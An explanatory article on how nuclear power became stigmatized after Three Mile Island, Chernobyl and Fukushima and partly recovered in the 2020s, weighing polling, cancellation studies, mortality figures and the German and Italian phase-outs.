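# The 2020s rehabilitation of nuclear power and what reverses technology stigma

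## Technology stigma and how nuclear power acquired it, 1950s to 2010

Nuclear power is electricity made with heat from splitting atoms, usually uranium. Commercial plants date from the 1950s, and for about twenty years governments and utilities in rich countries expected reactors to supply much of their electricity. Expansion then slowed almost everywhere. After accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011), many democracies stopped ordering reactors, and some decided to close existing ones. But in the 2020s, public support rose, governments repealed closure laws, Japan restarted idle reactors, and technology companies signed contracts for nuclear electricity. Because nuclear power fell into disrepute and then partly recovered, it also comes up in arguments about banning superintelligent AI.

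### Stigma, dread and taboo

Technology stigma is a lasting negative mark on a whole class of technology that leads people to shun it more than its measured risks alone would. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 work on discredited individuals. Piazza (2016), in *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries*, applies it to industries, where a company faces disapproval because of the category it belongs to, whatever it has done itself. A nuclear utility with a spotless safety record is stigmatized along with one that has had a core meltdown.

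Dread, a narrower term from risk research, is the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary, as distinct from its expected death toll. A taboo is stronger than a stigma. It is a shared prohibition that people feel as a moral rule rather than a calculation, so that even proposing the act discredits the proposer. Nuclear power was mostly stigmatized but not taboo, since governments, engineers and utilities kept arguing for it in public.

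People can also go along with a stigma they do not fully share. Piazza describes a study by Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2012) in which laypeople discussed nuclear fusion, a technology unfamiliar to most of the public. The word "nuclear" was enough to attach the stigma to fusion, but participants acknowledged the stigma as a cultural norm while making practical arguments for nuclear power. Such a norm could weaken faster than a conviction would.

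"Rejection" of nuclear power often refers to any of four conditions: the public dislikes it, the law forbids it, it costs too much, or nobody orders a plant. These conditions do not always occur together. Austria, Denmark and Ireland had made nuclear power illegal as of 2023. The United States never had a national ban, but its utilities ordered no reactors for decades. France built 58 reactors in its main program despite large protests. A lack of orders is therefore weak evidence of stigma, because even a technology that everyone admired would go unordered if it lost money.

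### Why reactors are expensive to build and cheap to keep

In a nuclear reactor, uranium nuclei split and release heat, which boils water into steam that drives a turbine and generator. Coal plants also use steam to generate electricity, but their costs are very different. Nuclear fuel holds roughly 10,000 times as much energy as fossil fuel, so a plant needs little of it, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of technologies that societies had reasons to use and did not. The study cites an estimate that construction makes up 80 percent of the total cost of nuclear power.

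The economist Lucas Davis says nuclear plants are expensive to build because most large components need special design, few suppliers in the world can make them, and specialized engineers must assemble them on site. His 2011 paper, *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate of $4,200 per kilowatt of capacity for a nuclear plant, against $2,400 for coal and $900 for gas. These "overnight" costs exclude interest, as if the plant were built in a single night.

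Interest adds a great deal to the cost of a reactor, because the plant can't sell electricity until it is finished. A dollar borrowed at 10 percent on the first day of construction grows to a debt of $1.61 if the project takes five years and $3.80 if it takes fourteen. Builders spend much of the money later, so the true markup is smaller, but delays add more to the cost when interest rates are high.

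Once a plant is built, its owner has already spent the construction money, so running it makes economic sense if the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel, staff and repairs. AI Impacts cites estimates from the investment bank Lazard of $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour for electricity from a new American plant, and $29 for keeping an existing one running. A country can therefore sensibly keep its working reactors open while refusing to order new ones.

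Low running costs do not always keep a nuclear plant open. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and was licensed to run until 2034, but its owner closed it in September 2019. Physics Today lists very cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons for the retirements of American reactors planned at the time.

### From Bodega Bay to Chernobyl

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the American nuclear industry to private companies. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". By 1974 the country had 54 working reactors and another 197 on order, according to Davis, and the Commission predicted that half of American electricity would be nuclear by the end of the century.

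Opposition to nuclear power is about as old as the industry and began before the first famous accident. It grew out of protest against nuclear weapons tests. In 1958 Pacific Gas & Electric planned a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Residents fought the project with help from the Sierra Club, a conservation group, and the company gave up in 1964. Piazza notes that historians date the American anti-nuclear movement from that fight. During the 1970s local groups formed a national coalition, won over prominent experts, pressed for stricter safety requirements and took projects to court. In West Germany, opposition similarly grew from a dispute over a plant at Wyhl into national organizations that included the Green Party.

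On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island suffered a partial meltdown. According to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, nobody died directly, and later studies found no clear link to long-term illness. But the accident damaged public trust. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) points out that the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen.

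Chernobyl was far worse. On April 26, 1986, negligent operation and serious design flaws led to explosions that tore open a reactor with no containment structure. The core burned and released radioactive material for about nine days. Soviet authorities waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and Swedish air monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Most of the fallout landed in Belarus, but rain brought some down on Scandinavia, the Alps, Wales and Scotland. This contamination closely fits the definition of dread because it was invisible, came from another country and was concealed by the government responsible.

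In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and found that growth in nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently, mainly in democracies. They argue that competing industries helped turn fear into policy. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies donated more to members of Congress after Chernobyl, and those donations were associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. These results help explain the politics of the late 1980s, but they don't show when American utilities stopped ordering plants, because the study tracks plants rather than orders, and the American plants that opened in the years up to 1986 had been ordered more than a decade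 earlier.

After Chernobyl, Italy went further than any other country in abandoning nuclear power. In a 1987 referendum on three technical questions about it, the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. Ukraine, where the accident happened, later got more than half its electricity from reactors. According to a Kennan Institute blog, nations nearer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than those farther away, which suggests that physical exposure to harm is a poor predictor of stigma.

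### Deaths per terawatt-hour

This avoidance was a stigma only if it was greater than the measured risk justified. That risk is usually measured in deaths per terawatt-hour, the electricity that about 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives about 25 deaths for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including deaths from both air pollution and accidents.

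Our World in Data calculates nuclear power's death rate by adding 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and dividing the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors produced from 1965 to 2021. The Chernobyl deaths are 30 people killed by the explosion or acute radiation sickness, 19 survivors of that sickness who died later, and an upper estimate of 384 deaths from thyroid cancer among people exposed as children. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the stress of evacuation.

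Much higher estimates for Chernobyl exist. The World Health Organization put the potential toll at 4,000 in 2005, and other reports from those years ran from 16,000 to 60,000. They assume that even tiny doses of radiation cause some cancers, and that many people received such doses. Later United Nations reviews found no persuasive evidence of these wider effects. Putting the higher totals into the same division shows how much depends on the dispute:

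| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Nuclear, 433 Chernobyl deaths | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 4,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.07 |
| Nuclear, 60,000 Chernobyl deaths | 0.64 |

Even by the highest estimate, nuclear power is several times safer than gas. The fossil-fuel rates are probably too low, because they come from a 2007 study of European plants with good pollution controls. Our World in Data estimates that the true worldwide rate for coal could be four to nine times higher.

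The measure omits radiation exposure from mining, for both nuclear power and competing energy sources, as well as land, displacement and money. Makarin and colleagues cite more than 500,000 emergency and cleanup personnel at Chernobyl and a bill of about $68 billion, and in 1991 the accident took 22 percent of Belarus's national budget. A voter could oppose nuclear power to avoid a small chance of losing a province without miscalculating. But someone who feared for their health and accepted coal as the substitute was choosing the far deadlier option.

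### Did stigma make utilities withdraw?

In *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, Alessandro Piazza and Fabrizio Perretti tried to measure how stigma affected the companies that built reactors. They began with the fact that American utilities canceled 39 reactors but completed 67 in the ten years after Three Mile Island. The accident affected every unfinished reactor at once, so it cannot explain why some companies finished theirs and others gave up.

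They began with 253 reactor units that federal regulators had approved, then excluded those completed before 1970 and those that a state government or a court had stopped. This left 214 units that utilities themselves completed or canceled between 1970 and 2000. To measure public disapproval, Piazza read about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power and coded each as positive, negative or neutral. They measured the intensity of stigma in a given year as the negative share of articles over the previous three years, and media exposure as the number of articles over the same period. They then used a logistic regression to estimate the probability of cancellation, controlling for factors including reactor type, the utility's size, fuel prices, protests in the state and whether the date fell after the Three Mile Island accident.

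A rise of one standard deviation in stigma went with an increase in cancellation of about 13 percent on average, with a range from 5 to 20 percent. Piazza describes this as a change in the odds, but a simpler linear version of the model gives a larger effect, an increase in probability of about 15 percentage points. The link was weaker when coverage was heavy. Piazza and Perretti attribute this to habituation, meaning that people stop reacting to bad news they hear constantly. Utilities that already relied more on reactors were less likely to cancel, which Piazza and Perretti attribute to a corporate identity built around nuclear power.

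The result is suggestive but weaker than it looks. The stigma measure is national and changes only by year, so two utilities that decided in the same year get the same score. Piazza and Perretti find the same shortcoming in explanations based on Three Mile Island. The measure can also reflect anything else that changed from year to year, and the model does not control for interest rates or growth in electricity demand. The coding makes this worse because it counts some bad economic news as stigma. One sample article coded as negative reports that reactor building is ending because of rising costs and slower demand. Piazza and Perretti checked whether the canceled reactors were more expensive and found no significant difference in estimated cost, but they could make estimates for only ten canceled units.

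Local data avoid the problem of national averages. In the dissertation's second chapter, written with Dan Wang, Piazza sorted 241 proposed units by whether a protest had taken place within 100 miles. Utilities canceled 73 percent of the units with a protest nearby and 23 percent of those without. Nuclear accidents within the same distance made little difference (45 against 47 percent). Protests may not explain the whole gap, because protesters may have picked projects that were already in trouble, and they had more years to protest projects that dragged on. In the first chapter's regression, protests in the same state did not raise the chance of cancellation.

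### The economic account

Koomey and Hultman explain the American halt differently. Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and then by about 3 percent after the oil shocks. Over ten years, 7 percent growth nearly doubles demand, while 3 percent growth raises it by a third. Utilities had ordered reactors expecting the faster growth to continue. Their margin of capacity above peak demand, which they normally aim to keep at 15 to 20 percent, jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and stayed above 30 percent through 1984. Interest rates peaked near 20 percent around 1980, which hurt reactors more than plants that are cheaper and faster to build. A 1978 law also let independent producers compete to supply power, so investors rather than captive customers began to carry the risk of a failed project.

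The dates support this account. Hultman and Koomey (2013) note in *Three Mile Island* that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Every reactor ordered after 1973 was cancelled. Officials at the time ranked the causes similarly. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, listed five causes, with slower demand growth first and the acceptability of nuclear power fourth, after finance and regulation. The chronology also counts against the argument in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the American fleet. It is much weaker evidence against stigma as a cause, because organized opposition was already fifteen years old when orders collapsed.

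The cost and stigma accounts both involve the regulatory ratchet, the tendency of safety rules to be tightened after incidents and seldom loosened. Reactors ordered in the 1950s took about five years to build, and those ordered in the 1970s took fourteen. Davis writes that most studies attribute the increase to rapidly changing regulation, which in several cases forced builders to redesign plants already under construction. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. If fear and activism drove the rules, then stigma partly caused the high costs, and the two accounts are compatible. If the rules instead fixed real defects, the early reactors were cheap because they were not safe enough. Koomey and Hultman think that some tightening after 1979 was clearly justified.

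*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links pro-environmental politics in American states to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, as one would expect if opposition raised costs. But costs also rose in France, which launched its nuclear program without public or parliamentary debate and where protesters achieved far less than those elsewhere. French costs went from $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1970s to $2,300 in the 1990s. Part of the increase therefore seems to come from the technology itself, although American costs rose more steeply.

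Better evidence would come from comparing nuclear and coal projects that the same utility had under way in the same year, since both faced the same demand and the same lenders. Utilities also canceled coal plants in this period, but fewer than half as many. The comparison would have to account for reactors' longer construction time before attributing the rest of the gap to stigma. Koomey and Hultman suggest comparing construction times with local demand growth, state by state. Adding a measure of local opposition, taken before a project ran into difficulty, would test the two explanations against each other. Neither pair of researchers carried out such a test. Utilities themselves did not separate the causes. A later GAO report, with data to the end of 1988, lists both increased costs and strong public opposition as obstacles to a new plant.

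The late 2000s offer a rough test of whether stigma still deterred American companies from building reactors. In September 2007 regulators received their first application for a new reactor in almost three decades, and over the following year companies applied to build 24. Natural gas was at its highest real price ever, Congress had passed subsidies in 2005, and a limit on carbon emissions looked likely. Any remaining stigma did not stop these companies from applying. Then gas prices fell sharply in 2009, the carbon bill stalled in the Senate, and applications nearly stopped, two years before Fukushima. By 2010 the chairman of one of the largest American nuclear companies was saying that it would not start building a new plant until the price of gas had more than doubled and carbon emissions cost $25 a ton.

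## Fukushima, reactor closures and the low point of support, 2011 to 2019

The American revival had already stalled when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck near Honshu, Japan's main island, on March 11, 2011. The earthquake and resulting tsunami killed more than 20,000 people and wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Within four months, the German parliament had voted to close every reactor in the country, and Italian voters had rejected a plan to build new ones.

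### What failed, and what killed people

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split atoms continue to decay. Electric pumps have to carry that heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut the outside power supply, the tsunami flooded the backup generators, and cooling failed. Three of the station's six reactor cores suffered severe damage, and very large amounts of radioactive material escaped.

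The radiation appears to have killed almost nobody. The Japanese government has attributed one death to it, that of a plant worker with lung cancer. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported no documented harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation (UN Information Service, 2021). It also expected no discernible rise in cancer, meaning that any additional cases would be too few to show up against the ordinary cancer rate. Doctors found many more thyroid cancers than expected among exposed children, but the committee thinks ultrasensitive screening detected abnormalities that nobody had looked for before. In *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, Kataoka, writing on behalf of a Japanese citizens' group critical of nuclear power, rejected the committee's conclusions as "unilateral."

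The evacuation killed far more people. On March 12 the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave. In April it extended the order to places where residents would receive an extra 20 millisieverts or more in a year, the lowest dose in the range that international guidelines set for emergencies. More than 150,000 people moved, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. More than 50 hospital patients died during the move or soon after, some of kidney failure or hypothermia. Nearly 1,500 evacuees over 65 died within about a year from the strain of their new living conditions.

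The larger count, of disaster-related deaths, is inexact. Toyoaki Sawano, a surgeon who spoke at the *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*, explained that "disaster-related death" is a legal term, not a medical one. Local committees certify cases after families apply, sometimes without a medical evaluation, and their standards vary.

Better evidence comes from nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city that lies partly 20 to 30 kilometers from the plant. The government had told people in that zone to stay indoors, but the homes evacuated within two weeks because staff and residents feared radiation and drugs and other supplies were short. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* (Murakami, Ono and colleagues, 2015) compared them with homes in the city of Soma that did not evacuate. In the 90 days after the earthquake,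 the death rate rose to about eight times its earlier level in the Minamisoma homes and about two and a half times in the Soma homes, which had been through the same earthquake.

Murakami and colleagues then put evacuation and radiation on one scale, the days of life expectancy lost:

| Scenario | Days of life lost |
|---|---|
| Hurried evacuation on March 22 (what happened) | 11,000 |
| Staying, with a first-year dose of 100 millisieverts | 5,800 |
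| Staying, with a first-year dose of 20 millisieverts | 1,100 |
| Prepared evacuation on June 20 | 27 |

The first row covers the 191 residents of three homes, who lost about 58 days each. The other rows count only radiation, for the residents and 184 staff together, so the last one assumes that a well-prepared move would have killed nobody. In these homes, evacuating did more harm than the radiation would have done. But leaving was not a foolish decision at the time, because nobody knew in mid-March how much more radiation the damaged reactors would release.

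### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power a decade before Fukushima. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to limit reactors to an average life of 32 years, and parliament made this law in 2002. Each plant got a quota of electricity and had to close once it had produced that much. The law also banned new plants. On this schedule the last reactor would have closed in about 2022. Angela Merkel, who then led the opposition Christian Democrats, called the deal a "destruction of national property", according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021).

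Merkel's government kept the ban on new plants but classed nuclear power as a "bridging technology" toward renewable energy. In December 2010 it extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and of the other ten by fourteen. About 40,000 people had marched against the plan in Berlin that autumn.

Germany had extended its reactors' operating lives three months before the tsunami hit. Fukushima was the first accident of such severity in a Western-designed light-water reactor, the common type cooled by ordinary water, so Germans could not blame it on Soviet engineering as they could with Chernobyl. On March 14 the government announced a three-month moratorium that suspended the extension and took the seven oldest reactors offline while experts reviewed the safety of the whole fleet. An eighth reactor was already out of service.

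On March 27, during the moratorium, the Christian Democrats lost the state election in Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed for 58 years, and the Greens got their first state premier. An ethics commission appointed by Merkel's government then concluded that Germany could do without nuclear power within a decade. On June 30 more than 80 percent of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted for a new phase-out law, which took effect on August 6. The eight idle reactors never restarted, and the other nine had to close by the end of 2022.

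The government based the law on the ethics commission's advice rather than on the safety review, which was the stated reason for the pause. According to *After Fukushima*, a history from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, the reviewers credited German plants with a "high degree of robustness" against external events, failures of safety systems and severe accidents, and recommended some improvements in emergency preparedness.

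The March 14 moratorium became permanent largely because it made closure the default for the eight reactors. By June, restarting them would have required a new decision, which a government that had just lost Baden-Württemberg would have had to defend. The exit also required little legal change. The 2002 quotas and the ban on new plants were still in law, so parliament only had to cancel a recent amendment. Once the Christian Democrats had voted for the exit, no large party was left to campaign for reversing it. The Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster exit and a clause in the constitution.

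Polls in the following years consistently found a majority for the phase-out. A different coalition was still defending it in December 2021, when the environment minister, Steffi Lemke, said in a statement from the economics ministry (BMWK, 2021) that it "makes our country safer". Utilities closed one reactor in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three more at the end of 2021. After Russia cut gas deliveries, the chancellor granted the final three a short reprieve in October 2022, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, and they shut down in mid-April 2023.

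### What the German closures cost

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated what Germany would have burned if it had kept its reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019 to predict how much each plant would generate each hour, given electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. They ran the model once with the closures and once with the reactors still operating, and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

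The economists found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, even after allowing for the faster growth of renewables. They put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, more than half of it the value of lives shortened by air pollution from fossil fuels. This range is lower than in their 2019 working paper, which estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion. If the earlier death estimate is roughly right, the closures caused about as many deaths in Germany every two years as the Fukushima accident and evacuation caused in Japan.

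The benefits of closing reactors are a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that these benefits would outweigh the costs only if policymakers significantly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident. Deschenes (2022), one of the three, concedes in *Out of phase* that the benefits are hard to measure because they depend on the probability of a very rare event and on how much a country will pay to avoid it.

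A more serious problem is that the comparison assumes the reactors would have kept running after 2011, as the 2010 extension allowed. Under the 2002 law, the oldest would probably have used up their quotas within a few years. The estimate is therefore a fair measure of what Germany gave up by closing working reactors, but it overstates what Fukushima changed relative to the 2002 plan.

Other estimates differ widely. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes up to March 2026. Both work out to about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so the gap comes mainly from how much coal and gas the reactors would have replaced, and over how many years, rather than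 from how deadly fossil fuels are. The carbon is harder to count as a loss than the air pollution, because German power plants fall under a Europe-wide cap on emissions, and more coal in Germany can mean less room to emit elsewhere.

The phase-out remained popular despite this. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported it, and suggests this is because people can picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant.

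### Italy's referendum

Italy had closed its last reactors in 1990, but in 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's government decided to return to nuclear power, and the utility Enel proposed four large plants. A small opposition party collected the 500,000 signatures needed to force a referendum on the new nuclear laws, and in January 2011 the Constitutional Court allowed the vote.

After Fukushima, the Italian government declared a moratorium of at least a year. Paolo Romani, the minister for economic development, wanted decisions "not influenced by the emotions of the moment", quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear issue back on Italian ballot* (2011). Ministers then argued that the pause made a referendum unnecessary. Opposition parties saw this as an attempt to avoid a vote the government expected to lose, since a March survey had found seven in ten Italians against new plants. The Court of Cassation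 ruled that the question had to stay on the ballot.

Italians voted on June 12 and 13. Ballotpedia's *Italian Referendum on Nuclear Power Growth, 2011* gives the final count as 94 percent for repealing the laws, on a turnout of just under 55 percent. The percentage overstates the consensus because most of those who wanted reactors had good reason not to vote. The referendum was valid only if half of the electorate took part, and Berlusconi had urged people to stay at home. Even so, about half of all eligible voters supported repeal.

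Dislike of Berlusconi helped bring out voters. The same ballot asked about water privatization and a law that let him skip his criminal trials. More than 90 percent voted against the government on every question, according to DW's *Losing face* (2011). It was the first referendum since 1995 to reach the required turnout. Berlusconi conceded that Italy would "probably have to say goodbye" to nuclear power stations. His government had paused its nuclear plans to save them and lost them anyway, whereas Germany's moratorium had led its government toward closure.

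### American closures and cheap gas

In 2013 American utilities retired four reactors at three plants, the first retirements since 1998 according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Two of the plants had broken down. Crystal River in Florida had structural damage, and San Onofre in California had badly damaged steam generators. San Onofre's owner decided not to repair them because of the expense and the length of the regulatory review.

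The third, Kewaunee in Wisconsin, was in working order and had a license until 2033. Its owner sold electricity on the open market, where the price is usually the running cost of the most expensive plant needed at that moment. That plant often burns gas, so when gas became cheap, every generator's income fell, while a reactor's staff and upkeep costs did not change. Kewaunee's long-term sales contracts were expiring just as wholesale prices dropped.

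Many other plants were in the same position. The energy researcher Jesse Jenkins reports that average prices in PJM, a large wholesale electricity market in the eastern United States, fell by 55 percent between 2008 and 2016, and cites estimates that half to two-thirds of American reactors may have been running at a loss. Cheap gas was the main cause of the price drop, though flat electricity demand and the growth of wind power may have contributed. Fear played a smaller part in the closures. Inside Climate News' *First U.S. Nuclear Power Closures in 15 Years Signal Wider Problems* mentions renewed safety worries and local opposition in 2013, but treats economics as the main cause.

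By the start of 2019, seven US nuclear plants had closed in six years, and owners had announced two more closures for that year, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and the remaining reactor at Three Mile Island. Yet US nuclear output had stayed at about 800 million megawatt-hours a year for over a decade. EIA (2019) attributes this partly to upgrades that raised the capacity of existing reactors. A new reactor also opened in Tennessee in 2016. After most of the closures, gas and coal plants replaced the lost output, much as coal did in Germany.

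### Gallup's series and its explanation

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favor nuclear energy as one way to provide electricity. These are the main readings up to the low point:

| Year | In favor | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | First time asked |
| 2001 | 46% | Opinion evenly divided |
| 2010 | 62% | Just after President Obama announced loan guarantees for two reactors |
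| 2011 | 57% | A few days before Fukushima |
| 2012 | 57% | A year after Fukushima |
| 2015 | 51% | |
| 2016 | 44% | 54% opposed, the first majority against |

Fukushima had no visible effect on the series within a year. Support fell later, without a new accident to explain it. Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, attributes the fall to energy prices. Gasoline was cheap, worry about the nation's energy situation was at its lowest in fifteen years, and people whose support for nuclear power had always been lukewarm saw less need for it.

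This explanation may be right, but there is little evidence for it. Gasoline powers cars, and the United States makes hardly any of its electricity from oil, so the explanation depends on a general feeling that energy is plentiful. The 2001 reading fits poorly because California had rolling blackouts that winter, so support for nuclear power should have been high. The lack of a recent accident doesn't rule out fear either, since a stigma can outlast the event that caused it.

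The size of the last drop is uncertain too. Each poll covered about 1,000 people, with a margin of error of 4 points, so a fall of 7 points is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The Scientific American blog post *Do the Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Energy?* cites a University of Texas poll from two months earlier with somewhat different results. But the decline since 2010 is much too large to be due to chance, and Gallup has not found a majority against nuclear energy in any later poll.

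### An experiment with hidden names

People who tell pollsters they oppose nuclear power may be judging its risks or reacting to its name. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They asked 1,226 Americans to put together an electricity supply for 2050 that would halve carbon dioxide emissions, using coal, coal with carbon capture, natural gas, nuclear, solar and wind as options.

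All participants saw the health risks of each technology, including the number of deaths in its worst accident. The worst-accident figure matters for nuclear power because an average would hide the rare disasters that people dread. Half of the participants also saw the names of the technologies, while the rest had to choose using only the figures.

Participants who saw the names chose an electricity mix with 6.6 percentage points less nuclear power. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* equates this to about 40 large reactors, and reports that without dread nuclear power would supply over 25 percent of American electricity in 2050. Abdulla and colleagues also say dread led people to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation in 2050. That figure is harder to reconcile with the others, since 6.6 points is about a quarter of a little over 25, so the difference in shares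 is the safer result to use.

Both groups had the same risk figures, so the difference must come from the names, but it may not all be dread. Hiding the names also hid the words "solar" and "wind", which Americans like. In a 2015 Gallup poll, reported in *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%* (Riffkin, 2015), 79 percent wanted more emphasis on solar power and 35 percent on nuclear. Some participants may have picked solar because they liked it, not because they dreaded nuclear power. Others may have remembered real drawbacks that death counts leave out, such as waste or the loss of land after an accident. So 6.6 points is probably the most that dread could account for in this experiment. A version that hid only the word "nuclear" would give a clearer answer.

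Even so, the result closely fits the definition of stigma. It also suggests, as Dove (2019) concludes from the study in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Deployment*, that safer reactors alone would not win people over. But the participants who saw the name did not reject nuclear power outright. According to figures in Axios, they still gave it nearly a fifth of the mix, about its actual share in 2019.

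They also did not have to pay for what they chose. In Axios's view, the price of new reactors and competition from cheap gas and renewables were holding nuclear power back more than public fear was. Parth Vaishnav, one of the researchers, replied that a carbon price would make nuclear power more attractive.

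## Climate change and the environmentalists who came to support nuclear power

Reactors burn no fossil fuel, and their carbon emissions per unit of electricity are about as low as those of wind and hydropower, according to the Good Energy Collective, a progressive American group that supports nuclear power. This mattered little in politics until governments set targets for cutting emissions. From the early 2000s, supporters increasingly presented nuclear power as a way to limit climate change, and some people who had opposed reactors as dangerous began to weigh that danger against the dangers of global warming.

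The British government adopted this argument early. In 2006, after an energy review, it concluded that nuclear power should help supply the country's future electricity. Greenpeace sued, and in February 2007 the High Court found the public consultation "misleading" and unfair. The government consulted the public again that year, using documents that focused on climate change and energy security. Before the second consultation closed, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would continue with nuclear power, and in January 2008 the government approved a new generation of plants. Critics complained that officials had paired nuclear power with global warming to get the answers they wanted.

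### Reluctant acceptance

*Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate* (Bickerstaff, Lorenzoni and colleagues, 2008) combined focus groups with a nationally representative survey on climate change and radioactive waste. When the groups discussed nuclear power alongside climate change, many participants who disliked reactors came to tolerate them. The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance", meaning that people supported nuclear power as the lesser evil without approving of it.

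In a national survey of 1,491 people in late 2005, by three of the same researchers, just over half said they would accept new nuclear stations if these helped to tackle climate change. But more than three-quarters thought that promoting renewable energy was a better way to tackle it. Most of the people willing to accept new nuclear stations therefore preferred renewable energy.

Measured support for nuclear power among people worried about climate change depends heavily on how pollsters word the question. Corner, Venables and colleagues (2011) surveyed 1,822 Britons and found that those more worried about climate change were generally less likely to favor nuclear power. When the question let people say they disliked nuclear power but would accept it, those more worried about climate change were more likely to support it.

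Studies disagree about whether people who worry about the climate are more likely to support nuclear power. *Nuclear energy acceptance in Poland* cites Chinese research that linked environmental concern to acceptance of nuclear power, and European research in which people with pro-climate attitudes tended to oppose it. In the United States, *Determining feature importance for actionable climate change mitigation policies* (2020) found that the perceived risk of climate change strongly predicted support for renewable energy but predicted support for nuclear power much less strongly. The results may differ because many of the people who worry most about the climate also distrust the nuclear industry, so the two attitudes partly cancel out in a survey.

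*Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) still uses "reluctant acceptance" for the British findings, and the same attitude appears in recent American polling. In ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025), 73 percent wanted to keep nuclear plants running until cheaper renewables were available. Reliability had more appeal than climate benefits, with 74 percent agreeing that nuclear plants were reliable and 69 percent backing them because they do not emit pollutants that harm health or the climate.

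### Does a climate message change minds?

Surveys can show that climate concern and support for nuclear power are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Jones, Eiser and Gamble (2012), in *Assessing the impact of framing on the comparative favourability of nuclear power*, ran three experiments using arguments from the 2007 British consultation. Each participant read one version of a short text. One version presented nuclear power as a way to cut carbon dioxide, another presented it as protection against insecure gas and oil imports, and a neutral version explained how a plant makes electricity. The first two experiments also had a version about waste. Participants then built an electricity supply for Britain from coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imported electricity, in which no source could provide more than half.

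In the first experiment, with 100 students, those who read the climate text chose significantly more nuclear power than those who read the neutral one. But they were no more convinced that nuclear power could combat climate change, and they worried more about its safety. Jones and colleagues think the text turned these students against coal and gas, leaving a gap they had to fill. The screen showed each source's current share, which was 18 percent for nuclear power and 4 percent for imports, so nuclear power looked like the normal way to fill it.

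The researchers then removed the current shares and repeated the task with 120 people. This time readers of the climate text used less coal and more renewables, but did not use significantly more nuclear power. A third experiment, with 178 members of the public, also found no significant increase. Participants gave nuclear power a little over a fifth of the mix on average, whatever they had read.

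Jones and colleagues had too little data to support their conclusion that the government's arguments had very little effect on preferences for nuclear power, and a small effect remains quite possible. Only 25 to 30 people read each text in the first two experiments, so the researchers were likely to detect only a large effect. When they pooled those two experiments, the nuclear share still differed significantly between texts, and they found no significant evidence that the effect had changed from one experiment to the next.

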